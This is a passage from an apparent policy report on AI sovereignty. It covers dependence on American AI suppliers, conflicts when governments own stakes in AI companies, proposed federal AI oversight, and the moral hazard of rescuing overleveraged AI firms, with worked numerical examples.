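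Washington has already bargained over other parts of the AI supply, as with the conditions it set for the Emirati data centre campus.

### The lesson of GPS

Europe has paid to escape a similar dependence before. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made its satellite navigation system, GPS, less accurate for civilians, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe funded its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that even allies will duplicate a service they cannot be sure of keeping. Europe feared losing access to GPS, but it also wanted work for its space industry.

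The comparison with Galileo helps explain why allies might pay for AI they could buy more cheaply from America, but it is a poor guide to whether the effort would succeed. Galileo began its first services in 2016, many years after the decision to build it, and was still useful because the task of finding a position on a map had changed little. An AI model that arrived even two years late would be far behind the leaders. Galileo also works without American permission once its satellites are in orbit, whereas Europe would need a steady supply of American chips to build new versions of a frontier model.

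Phones can use GPS and Galileo signals together, so Europe did not have to persuade anyone to give up GPS. A European AI model would have to win customers from better-known American ones. However, countries that lose access to an American model can already download a fairly good substitute, which is not possible with a satellite system.

AI also differs from GPS because private companies own it. The US government runs GPS and gives the signal away, so it loses no sales by denying another country access. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they will lobby against long cut-offs. The June order showed that a government can override the companies, at least for a few weeks.

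### What each hedge leaves exposed

Woodward and Rogoyski propose several protections for countries without frontier companies. None removes every foreign supplier:

| Hedge | What it could do in another cut-off | Dependence that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed access | Give allies a warning or an exemption | The American government's willingness to keep its word |
| Inference at home | Keep essential services running on stored models | American chips, and the developer of the next model |
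| Open-weight models | Provide a weaker substitute that nobody can switch off | Mostly Chinese developers, for new versions |
| Pooled regional capability | Give small countries a share in a larger facility | American chips, and agreement among the members |

Only the American government could guarantee continued access. A company can promise its customers a notice period, but it can't honour that promise if a government order takes effect immediately. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails, much like agreements on energy supplies.

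Some countries have leverage they could trade for access to foreign AI. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. But this leverage works slowly. If ASML stopped delivering new machines, existing factories could continue for some time. Anthropic's models, by contrast, disappeared in one evening. Retaliation would also hurt the countries trying to expand their own compute.

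A country that runs a model domestically is best protected if it stores the weights itself, because a local company renting out access could lose its own supply. If the stored model is a licensed American model, the country might still be unable to get the next version. Rozenshtein calls weights the clearest fit for export law, so the Commerce Department would have a stronger case for blocking a shipment of weights than it had for blocking remote use of Fable.

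A government doesn't need a licence to use an open-weight model, but it still needs the machines to run it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips working together. An open-weight fallback would also be weaker than the closed models, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary customers, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards.

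The larger problem is that a country could lose access to future versions. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop developers from releasing the next ones abroad. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether the Chinese government will license or lock down a model as capable as Mythos. Compliance Week argues that the government would need to add little to its existing rules to do so. A country could keep using the weights it had downloaded, but they would fall further behind newer models each month.

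Washington could also restrict this hedge. After reports in July that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, 179 start-up founders and companies urged it to preserve access, and a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly argued for open models. American limits might not bind foreign governments directly, but they could remove the models from the American cloud services that many countries use.

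Countries that pool their money can afford supercomputers, but the same companies still design the chips. The Emirati-financed supercomputer in India, for example, uses American chips. Each partner may gain some influence over the others, but this helps only if their interests stay aligned.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. A second American supplier would have helped less than usual in June, because both Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting their newest models by the end of the month. A Chinese supplier would reduce that risk but could expose sensitive data to another foreign government.

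Whether a local AI supplier is worth paying for as insurance against a cut-off depends on how much work it has to cover. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites a McKinsey estimate that local AI services can cost 10% to 30% more. Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year on foreign AI and would lose $15 million in another cut-off. Moving everything to a local supplier would cost an extra $1 million to $3 million a year. At $1 million, the move pays off only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 7%, and at $3 million, only if it is above 20%.

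Suppose that one-tenth of the work, such as defending hospital networks, accounts for $10 million of the possible loss. Moving only that part would cost an extra $100,000 to $300,000 a year, which would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of a cut-off were at least 1% to 3%. This ignores setup costs and assumes that the local service works equally well. One past cut-off is far too little evidence to estimate the true chance, but a government would need to be very confident that Washington would not cut off access before leaving its most essential services without a fallback.

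## Can a government oversee AI companies that it funds or owns?

A government can regulate a company it partly owns, but any rule that lowers the company's value also lowers the value of the government's shares. In the United States, government ownership of frontier AI companies is still mostly at the proposal stage, although the government already holds shares in Intel and several other chip and quantum companies.

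The US government regulates exports and tests some models, buys AI services, invests in suppliers, and promotes American AI abroad. These roles already conflict over chip sales to China. The government would lose $2.5 billion by refusing licences for $10 billion of H200 sales, based on the 25% share that Trump announced.

### How a stake changes the regulator's incentives

Suppose the government owns 5% of an AI company valued at $1 trillion, a stake worth $50 billion. If a new safety rule lowers the company's value by 10%, the government loses $5 billion on paper, more than the federal AI research budget for 2025.

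Owning shares in an AI company could make a government more reluctant to regulate it, because officials have to answer for public money in a way they don't for other people's. If a rule cut the company's value by $100 billion, a careful regulator would in theory count the whole loss as a cost of the rule, whoever owned the shares. But an administration that presents its stakes as good deals for taxpayers would also have to explain the government's share of the loss.

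Shareholders do have some interest in safety, because a disaster could ruin the company. Say that, without the rule, there is a probability *q* of an accident that makes the shares worthless and does another $2 trillion of harm to everyone else. The rule prevents the accident. The shareholders gain from it only if

*q* × $1 trillion > $100 billion, so *q* must be above 10%.

Society as a whole gains if

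*q* × $3 trillion > $100 billion, so *q* must be above about 3.3%.

When the risk is between 3.3% and 10%, the rule is worth having, but a government that thinks like a shareholder would reject it. This range is the same whatever the size of the stake, so a government with a 50% stake would make the same mistakes as one with a 5% stake, though its financial incentive to make them would be ten times as large.

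A government that owned shares in only some AI companies would have a financial reason to treat them better than their competitors. If it owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, for example, it would profit from buying OpenAI's products or restricting Anthropic's models. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, critics could question its judgement and legal authority. If the government had owned OpenAI shares, they could also have questioned whether it was acting to protect its investment.

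### The proposals for public stakes

In early June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted later that month that the White House had not said how much it wanted to own or what it would do with the shares. Fortune also cited a Semafor report that cabinet members disagreed, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favouring a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanting to use the shares to fund "Trump Accounts", the government's savings accounts for children.

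OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, according to a report summarised by Abdullahi (*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake by early July, according to a PYMNTS headline (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

On June 18, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would impose a one-time tax on many AI companies, paid in stock. Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government owned 50% of it. That would double the number of shares, so an investor who owned 10% of the company before would own 5% afterwards.

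The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. It would cover chipmakers and cloud companies as well as model developers. Companies that also have non-AI businesses would have 90 days to separate them.

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners, no more than four of them from one party, from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or have worked for them in the previous two years, and they could not take jobs there for five years after leaving the commission. Shareholders could not sue the directors chosen by the commission for putting public safety and workers' welfare ahead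 of profit.

These rules would keep the commissioners' own financial interests out of their decisions, but not the public's. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, including on direct payments to Americans. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, puts the fund at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 a person. A rule that lowered the companies' value by 10% would then cost each American about $100 a year, giving voters a reason to oppose it too.

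It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make these payments, and fast-growing AI companies seldom pay dividends near 5% of their value.

Another clause bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete. This sensibly protects customers, but it might get in the way of safety by stopping the commission from making all the companies slow down together, which is the kind of restraint that is most useful in a race.

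The bill has little chance of passing soon. It has only been introduced, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it becomes law, companies or their shareholders may challenge its constitutionality, according to the Congressional Research Service. The commissioners might also lose their independence, because the Supreme Court has in recent years narrowed the protections that stop a president from dismissing the heads of independent agencies.

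### How much control each kind of stake gives

The amount of money a government has in a company can be a poor guide to its power there. These are the main options for a company worth $1 trillion:

| Holding | Power to stop a risky model release | Government's paper loss if the company's value falls by 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, without votes | None, unless a contract adds it | $5 billion |
| 5%, with votes | One vote in twenty, and shareholders rarely vote on releases | $5 billion |
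| 50%, with votes and board seats | Its directors can block whatever needs a majority of the board | $50 billion |
| Golden share | A veto, if releases are on the list of decisions it covers | Almost nothing |

A non-voting stake is the worst of these for oversight, because it creates the conflict of interest without giving the government any control. A 5% stake with ordinary votes gives it little control, and even less if it has to follow the board's recommendations, as it usually must at Intel. It is unclear from the reports of OpenAI's offer whether the shares would carry votes.

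A golden share would be the best fit for safety because it gives control without a financial interest. But its holder can use it for purposes other than safety. The president holds the veto at U.S. Steel, and a golden share does not by itself require the holder to give reasons, hear the company's side or treat the company's competitors the same way. A law that let an agency block dangerous models could require all three.

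### What ownership could buy, and for whom

Supporters of public stakes argue that owning shares gives the government information and influence, and gives taxpayers a return. A board member appointed by the government could learn about a dangerous result months before the public does and object before the company releases the model. If AI makes a few companies enormously rich, shares would also give the public part of that wealth, including any rise in the companies' value that has not yet been taxed.

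A government can inspect an AI company, regulate its releases and tax it without owning any of it. These alternatives need legislation, though, and Congress has passed very little on AI. A company can agree to sell or give the government shares much sooner, so a stake may be the only influence available for some time. The stake's legal basis may be weak, since most of the federal agencies that now hold shares lack clear authority to own them.

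A company might offer the government shares because it expects protection from regulation. If a strict safety rule would cut the company's value by 10% and is otherwise certain to be adopted, giving away 5% of the shares leaves the other shareholders better off as long as it lowers the chance of the rule to about 53% or less. If the rule would cut the value by 30%, lowering the chance to about 88% would be enough. The more value a company expects to lose to regulation, the less protection it needs to make the gift worthwhile.

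This does not show that OpenAI wants protection, since it might hope for government contracts, help with electricity supply or public goodwill. But Abdullahi notes that the idea raises questions about regulatory conflicts, and they would arise whatever OpenAI's motive.

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, warns that putting the federal government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. It is criticising the Sanders bill, under which the risk is greatest because the government would own half of each competitor.

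Anthropic has shown some interest in public ownership but does not rely on it for safety. The Sanders bill cites an Anthropic proposal for a public fund that would spread the gains from AI more fairly and also "shape the sector's behavior", which suggests a role in oversight. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists five principles for AI safety legislation, and public ownership is not among them.

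### Do regulators go easier on companies their government owns?

The best evidence comes from American pollution and drinking-water rules, which apply to public and private facilities alike. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities among more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break the Clean Air Act. When they did, they were 20% less likely than private violators to be fined, though only 1% less likely to receive any punishment. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement.

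The small overall differences in punishment suggest that regulators still punished public violators but preferred milder penalties for them. This makes some sense, because taxpayers or customers end up paying a public hospital's fine.

Public bodies owned these facilities outright, whereas a 5% stake in an AI company would give the government much less reason to be lenient. But a city usually owned the facility while a state or federal agency enforced the rules. If the federal government held a stake in OpenAI, it would be both owner and regulator, so the conflict of interest would be more direct.

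Political connections seem to affect enforcement more than public ownership does. Thomas Lambert found in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019) that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take action against American banks that lobbied. The lobbying banks were also riskier, so good behaviour is unlikely to explain the difference. AI companies already lobby heavily, so keeping the government out of their ownership would not by itself keep enforcement impartial.

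In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that among Chinese companies in dangerous industries, workers died at two to three times the rate in those with politically connected executives. The pattern also appeared within individual companies as connected executives joined and left, so it does not simply reflect connected companies doing more dangerous work. The link was weaker in provinces where officials could not win promotion if they missed safety targets. This suggests that a government can reduce leniency toward connected companies by changing what it rewards officials for.

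Concern for local business may be enough to make a regulator more lenient, even when the government owns no shares in the companies it oversees. State and federal supervisors take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same banks, and found that federal supervisors downgraded ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The gap was related to how much weight state supervisors gave to the local economy. A national government that sees its AI companies as champions against China could be lenient in the same way.

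The closest American example of a government overseeing a large company it partly owned is General Motors. The government took about 61% of the carmaker in the 2009 bailout. In 2010, while the government was still GM's largest shareholder, its road-safety agency declined to investigate GM cars whose airbags had failed to open. GM began recalling the cars for a faulty ignition switch, eventually linked to 124 deaths, in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. The agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, so although the recall's timing looks suspicious, it does not show that ownership caused the agency to miss the defect.

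These studies all measure how strictly officials enforce existing rules. Frontier AI has few rules to enforce, so a government would show leniency mostly by not writing new ones. None of the studies tests for this, and it would be harder to detect because without a rule, there are no violations to record.

### The oversight now in force

The main federal arrangement for reviewing new models is voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that told agencies to design a framework by August 1 under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, it works in these steps:

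1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may then choose those partners together.

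The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or permit. It also focuses on cyberattacks, so a model could score low on the classified test and still help someone make a biological weapon. A separate body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers some other dangers. Major developers have signed voluntary agreements to let it test models for biological and cyber risks before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm.

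The order shows how promoting the industry can weaken oversight even when the government holds no stake. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) describes that version as broader and says the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and from technology executives.

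Ten days after signing the order, the government used export law to force Anthropic's models offline. It had a voluntary review and an emergency power, but no ordinary procedure for requiring tests or blocking a dangerous model at home. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary, so it did not create such a procedure.

Some binding rules come from elsewhere. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require approval before release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers that offer the most powerful models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks.

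### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Dario Amodei wants a federal law that makes much of this oversight compulsory. In June he had called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous AI, an idea that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. His essay of November 30 gives five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

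- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release, or even training, through a defined administrative process.
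- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Dario Amodei does not want the law to override stricter state rules in most areas or to shield companies from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

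The embedded evaluators would supply much of the information that supporters of public stakes hope to get from a board seat. They could also be more useful than a director because they can check whether safety controls work as the company describes, while a director sees what management presents to the board.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps by itself. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on future models, and it moved the training of its next model from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model built by his research group, the AI Futures Project:

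| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research |
| --- | --- |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | about 2 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks |
| One six-week delay in training a new model | 2 to 3 days |

These estimates are very uncertain, but the differences between them are still useful. Postponing one training run has little effect if research continues in the meantime, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer, and also wants a pause in AI research followed by talks with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

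### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Sacks argues that testing and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb but a small company with many custom models cannot.

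The argument about costs is sound but incomplete. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 20% from one earning $100 million. But whether the law would hurt small companies depends on which companies it covers.

In October Sacks had attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about the threshold, because a well-funded start-up can afford to reach it. A chip that does 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵, which costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. A leading model may soon cost more than $1 billion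 to train. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold regularly or by exempting companies with low revenue. The Sanders bill, which uses the same threshold, would require the Treasury to adjust it each year.

The charge applies less well to the waiting period than to the testing rules. The waiting period covers models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give their competitors time to catch up.

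Amodei and Sacks both have interests in the outcome. Amodei's company, Anthropic, could gain if testing costs kept out new competitors, and he acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that people accuse it of seeking regulatory capture. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and his industry invests in the start-ups he wants to protect. An industry can also capture policy by preventing rules, and his reported call before the May order was withdrawn is an example of the access that makes this possible.

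Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards light rules that deal with core concerns. One expert Stanton interviewed expects Trump to veto anything that passes, while another thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

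### Does competition with China require lighter rules?

The main security argument against strict rules is that they would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. If having the most capable AI gives a country a military advantage, the United States could be worse off building a safe model after China than building a riskier one first.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that its promises of a lasting lead, faster innovation and security are false. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Clear rules can help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty about their liability. Weakly regulated AI also gives enemies and terrorists better tools for propaganda and biological attacks. If each country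 drops its rules because the other might, both end up less safe and neither stays ahead.

Abiri's third point is the strongest, because a stolen or misused American model can harm Americans whichever country is ahead. The second is less convincing. Some rules reduce uncertainty, but a compulsory 60-to-90-day wait is meant to slow companies down, so it would be odd to defend it as a way to speed them up.

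The short lead can support either side of the argument. Abiri takes it to mean that there is little to gain from racing, but it also means that a modest delay could erase the lead. In August, Epoch AI estimated that China was about seven months behind. If the waiting period delayed American companies by two months and China did not slow down, the delay would use up about 29% of that lead. Lifland expects a longer delay, of 3.5 to 5 months, before AI can do nearly all office work, which would use up 50% to 71%.

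If the United States slowed AI development, China would probably slow down somewhat too, because its developers learn partly from American models. Amodei also wants to protect the American lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocking China's remote use of data centres, and preventing the theft and copying of models. He argues that with these measures the United States can regulate carefully and still keep its lead. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

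China's rules also weaken the claim that regulating AI makes a country fall behind. China requires companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch, and Chinese developers have still narrowed the gap with American ones. But those assessments mostly cover political content, so they offer little evidence of how much it would set a country back to require tests for dangerous capabilities or limit the speed of research.

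A government with a large stake in its AI companies would find it harder to judge fairly the argument that rules help China. Officials would have both a security reason and a financial reason to believe it, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason had persuaded the officials.

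## Would governments have to rescue a failing AI company?

A government might have to keep an AI company's services running after the company failed, but it could do so without repaying the lenders or saving the shareholders. If lenders expect the government to repay them, they charge less interest, so the company borrows more and its collapse does more damage.

### How an expected rescue raises the cost of failure

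Economists call this problem moral hazard: people who won't bear the loss from a risk have less reason to avoid it. Suppose a lender could earn 4% a year on safe government bonds. An AI company has a 10% chance of failing within the year, in which case the lender would get back only 40% of the loan. To do as well as with the bonds, the lender needs an interest rate *r* that satisfies

0.9 × (1 + *r*) + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.04, which gives *r* = 11.1%.

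Now suppose the lender believes the government would be 80% likely to pay the debt in full if the company failed. The lender's chance of a loss falls from 10% to 2%, and the interest rate it needs falls to 5.3%.

A company that can afford $1 billion a year in interest could then owe about $19 billion instead of $9 billion. If it failed, the unpaid debt would be about $11.3 billion instead of $5.4 billion. The larger debt would also make failure more likely, which these figures don't account for. Because the government has promised nothing, this risk doesn't appear in any budget, unlike the expected cost of a loan guarantee.

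The government could announce that it will never rescue the company, to discourage the borrowing, but lenders may not believe it because they can foresee what the government would do if the company failed. By then the borrowing would already have happened, and if a collapse would do $20 billion of harm to everyone else, paying $11.3 billion to prevent it would seem worthwhile.

The history of banking gives some reason to worry. *When is Less More?* (2025), a study of public support for banks, notes that private insurance was common before central banks and deposit insurance existed, and that it later disappeared.

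### Why an AI company might expect help

Governments rescue failing banks because frightened depositors can bring down sound banks too, and because businesses need banks to make payments. An AI company has no depositors, but its customers may include a military that can't replace it quickly, as well as hospitals and software companies that have built products on its models. Politicians also describe AI as a race against China. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that this language comes close to a commitment to "underwrite this market no matter what".

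On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking for help from banks, private equity and perhaps government. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*, she said a guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and increase the debt a company could take on. She presented both effects, which also appear in the example above, as advantages. When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly."

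Friar backed away from her remarks that night. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote on LinkedIn, as quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout* presents this alongside a podcast in which Altman called the government the "insurer of last resort" for AI. Altman said he had meant disasters such as a huge AI-driven cyberattack, not a company that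 had built too much.

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, answered on November 6 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". His reason, quoted in Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’* (2025), was that the United States had at least five major frontier model companies, and others would replace one that failed. On November 7, unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

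OpenAI's denial covered guarantees for its data centres, but not public support in general. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) says that in March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for tax credits, loans and other help for companies building AI infrastructure. In October it asked for an extension of the chip tax credit to more of the AI supply chain. Warren had already written to Sacks about the risk of a bailout, warning that compancould take on so much debt that the government would have to save them to protect the economy (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025).

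The administration's denial does not bind anyone in a future crisis, and Sacks has since left his post. In November 2026, President Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive and the company's shares soared, according to *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026), a report by the progressive news site Common Dreams. Critics called this the first AI bailout. "Bailout" is a stretch, since the intervention concerned who ran Nvidia and not its debts, but investors could reasonably take it as a sign that the president would act again.

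Sacks's argument about replacements is good when a single company fails through its own mistakes. The Pentagon found other suppliers within months of its break with Anthropic. But if AI earns less than investors expect, the replacements could run short of money at the same time.

### The Bank for International Settlements model

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) examines how that could happen. It is a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, but the views are the economist's own and not the bank's.

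In the model, AI companies compete for a few dominant positions. Investing more improves a company's chance of winning one, partly at its rivals' expense. Companies have no reason to consider their rivals' losses, so together they invest too much.

A much simpler example shows the effect. Three companies build data centres. Each unit of capacity costs 12 and earns 24 minus the total number of units built. Assume these earnings equal the unit's full value to society.

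| Units per company | Total units | Earnings per unit | Profit per company | Combined profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The three companies earn the most together when they build 6 units in total, or 2 each. But any one of them can then raise its own profit from 12 to 15 by building a third unit. This cuts each rival's profit from 12 to 10, so the three together lose 1. All three have the same incentive, so they end up building 9 units in total, 1.5 times the most profitable number.

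Debt and shared ownership can then turn overbuilding into a crash. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes circular financing, in which a large cloud company or chipmaker buys shares in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buying the investor's computing power or chips for several years. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses its investment and a customer, but still owes the money it borrowed to build data centres.

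If a failing AI company tries to sell its equipment, the most likely buyers are other AI companies, which may also be short of cash. A low sale price reduces the value of every company's equipment, which makes it harder for them all to borrow. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the losses from such fire sales grow with debt. One company's failure can spread to others, especially when a few companies are at the centre of the network connecting them. Companies also make a bust more likely by rushing to commit money early to get a head start.

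### How much overinvestment?

Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level under a conservative baseline. The numbers in the simple example were chosen to match this estimate. The estimate rises to about three times the efficient level where demand is less elastic, meaning customers buy only a little more when the price falls. In that case, new capacity mostly takes revenue from existing capacity.

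If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, one-third of it is excess, and if it is three times that level, two-thirds is excess. BIS expects the five largest American cloud companies to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026. If the model's ratios applied to that spending, about $330 billion to $670 billion of it would be excess.

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with data from company accounts and disclosed deals, and BIS also cites evidence from past technology booms. Both kinds of evidence leave room for error. BIS warns that companies disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and may pledge the same asset more than once. Its historical comparisons include the canal, railway and dot-com booms, which all ended in crashes, so they can't show how often a boom ends without one.

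BIS also used the model to compare a scenario where AI earns its full expected revenue with one where its productivity is half as high, some partnerships break up, and indebted companies sell assets at low prices. The industry's surplus after investment and debt payments shrinks as companies commit more money, and it can become negative in the worse scenario.

The efficient level depends on how useful AI becomes. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul's view that potential demand is "clearly vast" and could justify a large expansion. In *Financing the AI boom*, three other BIS economists, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), judged in January that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate, but they expected companies to rely more on debt. The BIS was more worried in its June annual report.

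A crash could also leave governments little time to plan. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Zhang Tao, a BIS official who thinks a correction could unfold much faster than past banking crises because so much of the money comes from hedge funds and private credit funds.

### What public money would add

The contest, debt and circular stakes drive Rungcharoenkitkul's estimates. The paper does not describe subsidies, expected rescues or the security value of domestic AI as causes, so their effects would add to those estimates.

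In the simple example, suppose the government pays 4 towards each unit, a third of its cost. Each company then does best by building 4 units, which raises the total to 12, twice the best level. Each unit earns only what it cost to build, but the companies still make a combined profit of 48, all of it from taxpayers.

An expected rescue can have the same effect without any upfront payment. If investors see a one-in-three chance that the government will cover the full cost of a unit, that chance is also worth 4 to them.

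Security could justify some of the extra building. If each unit added security worth 6 to the country, the best total would be 9 units, which the companies already build without help. A subsidy would make sense only if each unit's security benefit were more than half its cost. The case for subsidies is stronger in a country where no company would build without them.

### What a rescue would need to save

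The first security argument for a rescue is that it would keep services running. If a company shut down its machines, a military command or a hospital could lose a service before it had tested a replacement. A foreign rival could also obtain the company's model weights and hire its staff. Even if an American competitor bought the company, the government would have one fewer supplier, and the remaining ones would have more leverage over it.

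These are good reasons for the government to act, but they don't require it to save the shareholders:

| What the government wants to protect | What it could do |
| --- | --- |
| Essential services | Pay the running costs during bankruptcy |
| Model weights | Block a foreign sale and pay for security |
| Key staff | Pay them to stay, or help another domestic company hire them |
| Competition | Favour a buyer that isn't already dominant |

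Keeping a failed AI company's model running could cost the government much less than repaying the company's lenders. Suppose the company owes $50 billion and has assets worth $20 billion. Repaying all its lenders would cost the government $30 billion. If running the finished model for essential users costs $100 million a month, a year of service would cost $1.2 billion, which is 4% of the cost of repaying the lenders.

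American bankruptcy law helps a failing AI company keep operating, because it generally stops creditors from seizing the company's assets while a court oversees its reorganisation. But the company still needs money for electricity and staff, and private lenders may refuse to lend during a crash. A government loan that the company must repay before its older debts would cover these costs without rewarding the people who financed the overbuilding.

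### The rescue of the American car makers

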